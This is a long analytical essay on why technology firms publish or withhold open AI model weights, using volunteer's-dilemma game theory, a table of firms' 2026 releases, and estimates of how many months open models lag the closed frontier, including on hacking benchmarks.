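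The players would do best if exactly one of them volunteered, but nothing in the game settles which one. If they can't coordinate and are all alike, the natural solution is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone waits with the same probability q. For that to be stable, each player must be indifferent between volunteering and waiting:

U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1))

Solving for q gives q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that at least one player volunteers is 1 − q^N. If the cost is half the benefit, the results are as follows.

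| Number of firms | Chance that a given firm acts | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% |
| 10 | 7% | 54% |

As the number of firms grows, each becomes so much less willing to act that the chance of at least one acting falls. With a very large number of firms, that chance approaches 50%.

This calculation keeps U the same however many firms there are, but U shrinks if firms sell the same complement, because they have to split the gain from a free model. In the worked example, the complement sellers together gained $5bn from a model that cost its supplier $1.8bn, including training. A single firm with the whole market would net $3.2bn and would certainly supply the model. If two firms split the market equally, each gains $2.5bn from a free model, and the equilibrium chance that at least one supplies it is 48%. With three equal firms, each would gain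 only $1.67bn, which is less than the cost, so none would supply it. These figures assume that only the supplier bears any cost. U doesn't shrink if the new firms sell different complements, because a cloud company that joins a chip maker, for example, brings a gain of its own.

People in experiments free-ride less than the theory predicts. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993), students chose whether to volunteer at a cost of half the benefit. In groups of two, 39% waited, compared with a predicted 50%. In groups of five, 72% waited, compared with a predicted 84%. If the students' choices were independent, somebody would volunteer in about 85% of the pairs and 81% of the groups of five, so group size would hardly matter. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often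 in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers, which contradicts the theory. Although students deciding over a few dollars are a poor guide to companies deciding over a billion, these results are a reason to put little weight on the fall from 75% to 54%.

Firms also differ in size, so the symmetric equilibrium may not be a good guide to their behavior. When players have different costs, the mixed equilibrium oddly makes the player with the lowest cost of helping the least likely to help. In Diekmann's example, three bystanders watch someone drowning, and only one of them can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the two who can't swim are more likely to jump in. His experiment found the opposite. In pairs where volunteering cost one player 10 and the other 50, for a benefit of 100 each, 5% of the low-cost players left it to their partners, compared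 with 81% of the high-cost players. The high-cost players seem to have expected their partners to act. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2018) also concludes that inequality helps a group find a volunteer.

If firms behave similarly, the number of sellers of complementary products matters less than whether one of them obviously has the most to gain. A dominant chip maker may pay for an open model while the other firms wait for it to do so, and adding ten smaller firms would make little difference.

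Some players would rather act themselves even when someone else is willing. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, ran an experiment in which all but one member of each group received a $10 bonus, and any of them could give up $1 or $4 to help the one who had missed out. Depending on the cost and on whether donors received public recognition, 15% to 36% of people volunteered at the first possible moment, although they could have waited to see if they were needed. The economists call them "let-me-do-it" types. For them, the satisfaction of being the one who helps outweighs the cost, so they have no reason to wait for someone else. If some people are like this, larger groups are more likely to include a volunteer, as in the first calculation.

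A firm can be in this position for purely commercial reasons. For instance, it may want developers to use a model that runs best on its own chips, and another firm's release would not achieve that.

### Finished models and the reward for breaking ranks

The volunteer's dilemma fits the decision to train a model for release much better than the decision to publish a finished one. A firm that would have to train a model saves the whole training cost if somebody else releases one first. A firm with a finished model has already spent that money and can't save it by waiting. Publishing may also still be profitable after a rival has released a model, as it was for the 40% firm in the worked example, whereas a second volunteer in Diekmann's game only loses. A firm has no reason to wait for the others if publishing is profitable whatever they do.

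So the claim that more firms selling complementary products means more releases is more plausible for firms that train strong models for their own products anyway than for firms that would have to train one specially.

A firm can gain more from releasing a strong model when other firms withhold theirs, because strong models stay expensive and a release can lower their price further. In the worked example, a rival's release cut the 40% firm's gain from $1.2bn to $0.2bn. If its rivals withhold their models, the firm still stands to gain the full $1.2bn, so deterring it would take an expected liability above $1.2bn rather than $0.2bn.

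But selling access also becomes more profitable when other firms publish nothing, because a good closed model then keeps a larger lead over the best open one. In the data from *Open Sourcing GPTs*, developers with larger leads were less likely to publish. The 40% firm would keep its model closed if its rivals' restraint raised the access revenue at stake from $0.5bn to more than $1.7bn. Firms with a large complement business and little income from models should therefore be the most tempted to publish when others don't.

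In 2026, restraint wasn't keeping prices high everywhere. UA.News cites figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter, where the average price of a paid token fell by 83% between early January and mid-November while total spending rose 7.6-fold. The figures leave out free models and don't separate open models from closed ones, and the average would also fall if customers moved to cheaper models. But where prices have already dropped this far, another free model can't lower them by as much.

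### Where one release falls short

A willing firm has to be able to build the model. If only three of the ten firms are close enough to the frontier, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance of a release is 27% instead of 65%. One willing firm that is further behind can still be enough to make the capability public, but it will do so later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral on whether to ban open weights, puts the best open model about six months behind the closed frontier. It argues that if the closed systems are well-behaved, they could use those months to warn people and help them prepare.

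People also need hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Quantization, which stores each number less precisely, can reduce this to about half a terabyte. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to restrict open release at the frontier, points out that anyone with the weights can do this and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge. Even the smaller version needs specialized machines. Most people would have to rent them or use a company that hosts the model. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can, but it has no control over a well-funded group that runs the model on its own machines.

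A released model also becomes less impressive as newer ones appear. Eight days after Mistral published Large 4, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which by Anthropic's own figures scored 69.9% on a software engineering test where Opus 5.5 had scored 62.3%. Google and OpenAI followed with new flagships by 18 November, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records, and all of these models are closed. Large 4 probably became less valuable to anyone who wanted the best model, but it became no worse at finding software vulnerabilities. Whether it became less dangerous depends on whether defenders used the newer models to fix those vulnerabilities first.

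Having the weights of one model doesn't enable people to build the next one. According to Astral Codex Ten, some early critics of open AI feared it would, because they expected progress to come from algorithms that could leak. People with open weights can use and adapt a strong model, but most lack the computing power to advance the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap between open and closed models "resets every release cycle". To keep open models near the frontier, somebody has to pay for training again in each cycle, and a firm that paid for the last model can leave the next one to somebody else.

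## What have firms with complementary businesses actually released?

By late 2026, most large technology firms that earn their money from products that complement AI models had released the weights of some models, but the firms with the strongest models kept those closed. The best downloadable weights came mainly from Chinese companies whose main business is selling models.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general ability into a single Intelligence Index. It launched version 5 on 27 October 2026 with many new tests, so scores from older versions are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Among models with published weights, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied for the top score at 32. The index also lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, as an open-weight model, although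 Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best open model was therefore 12 points behind the leader if Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted, and 26 points behind if only models that people could download are counted.

The table gives version 5 scores in parentheses where Artificial Analysis announced one. A dash means that reports of the release gave no reason.

| Firm | Main source of income | Strongest weights published | Strongest closed model | Stated reason |
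|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full, October 2026 | Publishes so that a few companies don't control AI; withholds over safety |
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron series | None known | Competition, and customers' control over their own AI |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | Earlier Qwen models | Qwen flagship, November 2026 | — |
| Google | Advertising, cloud | Gemma series | Gemini 4 Argon (50) | Signed the same letter as Nvidia |
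| Xiaomi | Phones and other devices | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | None known | — |
| Tencent | Games, advertising | Earlier Hunyuan models; unclear for Hy4, November 2026 | Unclear | Reduced Hy4's cyber abilities before release |
| DeepSeek | Model access, with a hedge fund behind it | V4.1 Flash (32) | None known | Respect and appeal to talent |
| Moonshot AI | Model access | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46), weights pending in October | — |
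| Z.ai | Model access | GLM-5.3, August 2026 (32) | None known | — |
| OpenAI | Model access | gpt-oss, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra (57) | Published gpt-oss partly because it was behind the frontier |
| Anthropic | Model access | None | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Supports open weights only without dangerous capabilities |

Tencent's row is uncertain because The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* reports the release of Hy4 but not whether it included the weights. The closed models have also improved since October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the index in November.

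### Meta's two reversals

Meta has changed its release policy twice while advertising remained its main business. In his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg came close to making the complement argument. He wrote that Meta did not sell access to models, so publishing its Llama models did not undercut its revenue. In the release condition, this means R was close to zero. Meta also had the defensive motive that Gwern describes, because Zuckerberg feared depending on a competitor's closed model after seeing Apple restrict what Meta could build for phones.

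A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Meta also delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model (AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, 2025). In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, without releasing its weights. Meta offered a private preview only to outside developers it selected, which Fortune (2026) considered more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

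Meta resumed releasing open models on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger Muse model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its license as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to use and alter the model commercially. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta would resume releasing some open models now that its new AI division was up and running. The industry analyst Patience notes in *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier.

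Meta released those weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta calls it the most capable open-weight model from an American company, but this claim rests on the company's own tests, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Three days earlier, Meta had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, but did not release its weights.

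Meta had also begun to sell access to its models. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* lists Muse Wonder at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and says the fuller version comes with coding subscriptions at $50 or $200 a month. ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an AFP report, describes Meta as trying to diversify beyond advertising. Publishing Muse Wonder would now put revenue at risk, so R is no longer close to zero, and the release condition would predict that Meta keeps the model closed.

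The safety explanation fits the dates too. Zuckerberg's warning came more than eight months before Meta launched Muse Spark, and he says Meta later delayed its Muse product for several months to work on safety and security. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others would be able to modify it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*. But in mid-2025 Meta was already spending billions to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it may have planned to sell what it built. The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish the safety motive from the commercial one.

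Meta gave up little revenue by releasing Muse Spark Open, and the release probably added little risk, because developers who wanted a strong open model for coding already had Kimi K3. In a coding test that Meta itself reported, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 against K3's 85, although it did better than K3 in a test of choosing and using tools.

Meta has also made models cheaper by charging less for a closed one. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a newsletter article from July 2026, describes how Meta priced the closed Muse Spark 1.1 below most comparable models. Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins." Meta can cover its costs from advertising, but companies that depend on model sales cannot. A low price puts pressure on rivals much as free weights do, but Meta can still monitor how people use the model and raise the price later. Customers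 who fear an increase may prefer weights, since Meta can never take those back. But with customers who accept that risk, Meta can get the benefit of cheap models without publishing weights, which weakens the third premise of the argument.

Advertising also gives Meta no obvious way to earn money when other people run its weights. Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI all host Muse Spark Open for paying customers. Meta also tuned the model to run on two Mac Studio computers, so Apple may sell more of them. Patience sees Meta's reopening as a way to distribute its models on hardware it does not control. The reopening may also have been political. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the essay Zuckerberg published alongside Muse Glimmer criticized American restrictions that he said benefit foreign laboratories.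 His criticism is more persuasive when Meta has just published an American alternative.

### Clouds withhold, hardware makers publish

Alibaba had more success with open weights than any other company. The newsletter Technically reports that downloads of its Qwen models from Hugging Face passed a billion by March 2026. It also cites a count in which 70% of developers who built new models from existing ones used Qwen, while the share using Llama fell from about 40% to around 10%.

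By April 2026 Alibaba had kept its best model proprietary for the first time. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the Stanford scholar Graham Webster attributes this to company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept releasing open models under the same government. In July the investor Tom Tunguz still listed Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, then in preview, among coming open releases. But in November Alibaba again unveiled a flagship without releasing its weights.

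Alibaba's cloud business may explain this. Free models increase demand for the cloud, but Alibaba can also use the cloud to sell closed models. If Alibaba publishes its best model, any other cloud can host it and compete for the same customers, who would otherwise have to come to Alibaba or one of its partners. Owning a cloud therefore raises both sides of the release condition, the gain from more computing sales (sΔV) and the revenue at stake (R). R probably grows faster than sΔV as the model improves. Alibaba may also have had less to gain from publicity once Qwen was the most popular open model family in the world.

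Alibaba may have had a different reason for withholding its latest flagship in November. The Business Times connects the decision to a series of warnings from the Chinese government, including draft export rules for AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Webster's comparison with other Chinese developers dates from July, before those rules, so it cannot show why Alibaba withheld the model.

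Google, which also has a large cloud business, publishes the Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. Baidu, whose main business is search advertising, published the weights of a lower-cost model in November 2026. Amazon waited until December to release its first open-weight model. CNBC, as relayed by UA.News, described that release as part of an effort by American companies to win back developers, at a time when Chinese laboratories accounted for about three quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint analyst quoted in the same report, thinks open models may steer work to a company's cloud and hardware, but that lasting revenue from this remains uncertain. If the largest cloud companies expected to gain much from giving away strong models, they would probably have released better ones sooner.

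Hardware makers fit the argument more closely. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, plans to expand the series, and is not known to sell a stronger closed model. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93bn, and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. At that price, the purchase is better evidence of Nvidia's interest in open models than anything Huang has told interviewers, although Nvidia may also have bought the site for its customers or staff.

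Xiaomi published MiMo-V2.6-Pro the same month, TechNode reported. Xiaomi claimed that the model beat GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index. On version 5, no model with published weights scored higher than DeepSeek's and Z.ai's.

Nvidia and Xiaomi fit the earlier prediction that firms selling hardware to other users of AI have the strongest incentive to publish their models. But they are only two firms, and neither had a model near the top of the index. No firm that earns most of its money from hardware has led the field, so we don't yet know whether one would give away a model that customers would pay a lot for.

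### Strong releases from firms that sell models

A developer doesn't need a complementary business to release a strong model openly. DeepSeek and Z.ai published the two best models available for download in October, and both mainly sell access to models. Mistral, which published Large 4 in November, is in the same business. MBZUAI, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, has no large product business to support, yet it published a 375-billion-parameter model in September, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports.

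The argument makes a testable prediction only if the complement is a source of profit separate from the model itself. These companies earn money by hosting their own published models, which could be counted as a complement under Taboga's distinction between the weights and the service around them. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell hosting, tools and contracts together with their models, and they keep their best weights private. If hosting your own model counts, then every developer here except MBZUAI has a complement, and having one can't explain why some firms publish and others don't.

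These releases make it more likely that strong models will be released openly, but they weaken the claim that profits from complementary products are the reason. If Z.ai would publish strong weights without owning a phone or chip business, removing the complement incentive from every large technology firm would not keep such weights private.

Complements may matter more for how long a company can keep releasing open models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), by the researcher Nathan Lambert, treats the long-run future of open models as a question of economics more than of ability. A company without another source of profit has to pay for its next model with investors' money or with sales that its own free weights may reduce. AI Frontiers argued similarly in 2025 that only firms with lucrative side businesses might share frontier models without a direct return, and perhaps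 only for a time. Meta and Alibaba, which both have such businesses, have since withheld their best models.

### Better predictors than the line of business

A firm's lead over the best open model predicts whether it releases its own best model better than its main business does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept models closed that were far ahead of anything available for download, although Google makes most of its money from advertising and the other two sell models. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Nvidia and Xiaomi had no such lead and released their models openly. Habibi found the same pattern in older data. Alibaba may be an exception, depending on how good its closed flagship is.

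Kimi K3.1 Pro could become a stronger exception. It scored 46 on the index, 14 points above the best model with published weights, and Moonshot has no other business to subsidize it. If Moonshot publishes the weights while that lead lasts, a firm without a complement will have given away a model it could have sold at a premium. Otherwise, the most promising "open" model on the index will remain closed.

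Firms with a large lead sometimes publish an older or smaller model. AI Frontiers described this in August 2025 as "an unspoken consensus" among American developers. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before its closed GPT-5, and approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the frontier. Meta seems to have done much the same when it released Muse Spark Open three days after Muse Wonder, even though Meta has a large complementary business and OpenAI doesn't. Google's open Gemma and closed Gemini models also fit this pattern. So for firms near the frontier, having a complementary business has not predicted the release of their best model, and a firm can release a weaker model without having such a business.

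A complementary business may still affect which weaker model a firm publishes. Muse Spark 1.2 had been one of Meta's main products and was ten weeks old when Meta released its open version. A firm that depended entirely on selling access might have waited longer or published something smaller. One release is not enough to establish this, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is too old for a fair comparison.

Limited computing capacity explains some of the rest. A developer that cannot serve all its customers cannot collect all the revenue a closed model could bring in, so it loses less by letting other companies host the weights. Moonshot was in this position when it paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3. Alibaba, which has its own cloud, and Meta, which could spend as much as $145bn on AI in 2026, have much more capacity, and both kept their best models closed. By this reasoning, a large computing business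 can make a firm less willing to publish a model, because the firm is better able to sell access to it directly.

Reputation helps a new company more than an established one. Foreign customers who have never heard of a startup can download its model and test it on their own machines without sending the company any data. Alibaba closed its flagship after Qwen had become famous, which fits this explanation and the revenue explanation equally well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave another reason in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said open release was more a cultural act than a commercial one, that it earned the company respect, and that technical staff found it rewarding when others built on their work. This would help with recruitment, but nobody has measured how many researchers a release attracts. Meta staffed its new AI division largely by spending heavily to hire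 people away from competitors, while it was becoming less open.

State encouragement may explain why so many Chinese firms publish their models, but it can't explain why Alibaba withheld its best model while three of its competitors published theirs. Webster argues that the Chinese government has the power to restrict open releases, so the fact that it had not done so by July 2026 suggests that officials were not worried enough to act. But tolerating open releases is weaker than encouraging them, and by then the commerce ministry had reportedly begun to discuss limits on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

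A firm that could train a model cheaply would also have less need for profits from complementary products. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If he is right, Anthropic paid for some of the work behind a model that Moonshot gave away. But Kratsios is an official of a rival government, and his accusation does not prove that Moonshot did this or show how much it would have saved.

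These explanations overlap. A company that is behind the frontier often also lacks computing capacity, needs publicity and has little access revenue to lose. The table covers only eleven firms, and several changed course within a year, so the record cannot show how much each factor contributes. It does rule out the simplest version of the argument, that a firm's main source of profit predicts whether it will publish its best model.

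### Who signed the July 2026 letter

More than 250 organizations, including Nvidia, signed the joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Many sell something that people use with models. The signatories include Nvidia's fellow chip makers AMD and Intel, and the computer makers Dell, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google also signed, as did companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda that rent out computing for AI. Application companies that signed include Notion, Replit, Perplexity, SAP and Uber. All four companies mentioned above that host Muse Spark Open signed.

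The letter's timing suggests that the companies behind it wanted to protect access to Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and the US Treasury Secretary had since said that the White House could sanction Chinese developers of frontier open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the large technology companies behind the letter had business interests in open models, which by then came mainly from China, and that Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their own services. The letter is therefore some evidence for the second premise, that sellers of complements gain from cheap models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would pay to supply those models themselves.

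Signing the letter is a poor predictor of whether a company releases models. The letter asks governments to expand access to computing, invest in shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models," but it doesn't commit any signatory to publish a model. Amazon signed more than four months before it introduced an open-weight model of its own, and Google signed but kept Gemini closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which published some of the strongest weights of the year, are not among the signatories of this American letter.

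OpenAI's signature is the clearest example of how little signing the letter may reveal about a company's interests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both joined after the letter first appeared. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, whose low prices threaten both companies. If that report is right, OpenAI supported open weights in public while trying to limit competition from them. These positions don't directly contradict each other, since OpenAI may favor American open models and oppose Chinese ones.

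Anthropic didn't sign the letter. It had a commercial reason to stay away because it sells access to closed models, but OpenAI had the same reason and signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He wants safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed, and action against industrial-scale distillation. The letter defends distillation as a widely used technique and warns against sweeping restrictions on it, so Anthropic had grounds to refuse even if it had no objection to open weights. Apple didn't sign either, although Meta would soon tune an open model for Apple's computers.

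## How should this incentive change forecasts of when capabilities become public?

A firm that is willing to publish can only make a capability public once it has a model with that capability. Forecasting the date therefore means estimating two delays for each firm. Catch-up time is how long the firm takes to reach a capability that the frontier already has. Holding-back time is how long it then keeps the weights private. The capability becomes public when the first firm gets through both delays, so

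open-weight lag = min over all firms i of (t_i + w_i)

where t_i is firm i's catch-up time and w_i is its holding-back time. For a firm that never publishes, w_i is infinite. The developer that reached the capability first has a catch-up time of zero, so the lag can't be longer than that developer's own holding-back time.

### An example with three firms

Suppose firm A catches up with the frontier in two months but never publishes. Firm B catches up in five months and firm C in seven, and each publishes as soon as it catches up. The lag is five months because B is the first to publish. The table shows how various changes would affect the lag.

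| Change | New lag |
|---|---|
| B stops publishing | 7 months |
| C stops publishing | 5 months |
| B and C both stop publishing | No release until A changes its policy or another firm catches up |
| A starts publishing at once | 2 months |
| A catches up in one month instead of two | 5 months |
| Every firm catches up two months sooner | 3 months |

Restraining B alone adds two months to the lag, while restraining C alone adds nothing, although C is just as willing to publish. If C is the only one of the three with a complementary business, its profits from complements don't affect the date as long as B publishes. But if B runs out of money or changes its mind, C's willingness to publish keeps the lag from exceeding seven months.

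B's restraint could add more than two months if C depends on B's work. For example, DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen weights, and a firm in that position would take longer to catch up without those weights.

Catch-up times are also uncertain, so having more willing firms can shorten the expected lag even if they are all equally good. If a single firm is equally likely to need four months or eight, the expected lag is six months. With two such firms whose delays are independent, it is five months, because there is only a one in four chance that both need eight.

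### What profits from complements can change

Profits from complements mainly affect holding-back time, because they influence whether and when a firm wants to publish a finished model. Some firms that publish their weights already hold them back for only a few weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies that test AI models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai said it would delay GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meta took about ten weeks to publish the weights of Muse Spark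 1.2.

If Z.ai is the first willing firm to match a capability, a stronger incentive to publish can bring the public release forward by at most about two weeks. The lag would shrink by months only if a firm with a much better closed model, such as Google, began to publish it.

The weaker models that firms near the frontier have published barely affect when a capability first becomes public, because people could often already download something as good. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives OpenAI's gpt-oss a score of 141 on its index of general capability. Eleven days before gpt-oss was released, Alibaba published a Qwen model that scores 146.

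A weaker incentive can have a much larger effect, because there is no upper limit on how long a firm can hold a model back. If the fastest firm willing to release openly decides to keep its next model closed, as Alibaba did with its flagship, the lag before the capability becomes public jumps to the next firm's total lag.

Firms can also hold back one ability and publish the rest of a model. The Business Times reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Tencent did with Hy4. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told the paper that leaving offensive material out of training is a good compromise but can't eliminate the risk. If more firms do this, the lag for hacking could grow while the lag for ordinary programming shrinks. A forecast based on general test scores would then be too early for hacking.

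Profits from complements can shorten catch-up time too, since a firm that expects to gain from a release may spend more on training. But catch-up time also depends on the cost of reaching a given level of ability, which has fallen for everyone.

### How followers catch up

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which scores 126 on Epoch's index. Moonshot used a little over a quarter as many operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026 and which scores 148. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores only two points higher than Kimi K2.5 but may have taken eleven times as much computing to train, though Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

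Better algorithms and data probably explain much of the saving. Distillation could also explain some of it, because an estimate of the computing used to train a student model leaves out the computing used to train its teacher.

A developer can sometimes catch up without training a new base model. ExploitBench tests whether an AI system can turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Z.ai's score rose from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 in June to 54.4% with GLM-5.3 in August, although both models have the same base, as KrASIA reports. Z.ai attributes the gain to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. UK AISI and CAISI also measured 24% for GLM-5.2, so the starting figure is reliable, but the later one is Z.ai's own measurement.

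Distillation shortens catch-up time because a follower can learn from a better model's answers instead of working out what a good answer looks like by trial and error. Anthropic publicly alleged distillation in February 2026, five months before the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of it. If the accusations are right, a frontier firm helps its followers catch up whenever it sells them access. But even if distillation were proven, it would be unclear how many months it saved, because the follower might have caught up almost as quickly without it.

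A follower can distill a model only if it can get the model's outputs. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so a competitor couldn't open an account and collect its answers. Frontier firms can therefore make followers take longer to catch up by restricting access, though they lose sales by doing so.

Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much worse than the leading American models at writing exploits. This would make sense if Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from the public versions of American models, whose safeguards limit help with hacking, but this explanation is only a guess.

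### How long is the lag?

Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a test of machine-learning skill. They did so with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had a capable open competitor within four months, DeepSeek R1, although R1 did not fully catch up.

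Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and later found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day of the later period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

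Epoch's average lag of four months counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is "not significantly better." To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and the open model had to come out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

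The lag also depends on which closed model one counts from. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. That was more than eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores slightly lower, and five months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores slightly higher. Counting from GPT-5's release measures how long its level of ability took to become public. Epoch's method gives a shorter lag because it counts from the later date when the frontier moved beyond the open model's level.

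Hacking is the capability measured in the most detail. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from work a data analyst could manage to work that needs a computer security expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

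The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack without help. On a range called The Last Ones, the model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges, and it warns against applying either kind of result to other capabilities.

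CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches it with GPT-5.4 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. The estimates of GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models range from 3.4 to nearly 7 months.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
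| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Later figures are at the high end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study that puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. It also lists a September study in which open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The tests differ, so these numbers don't show that the lag has grown since the summer. Four to seven months is a reasonable starting range for a forecast, and a single benchmark is not enough to narrow it.

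### Equal scores and equal ability

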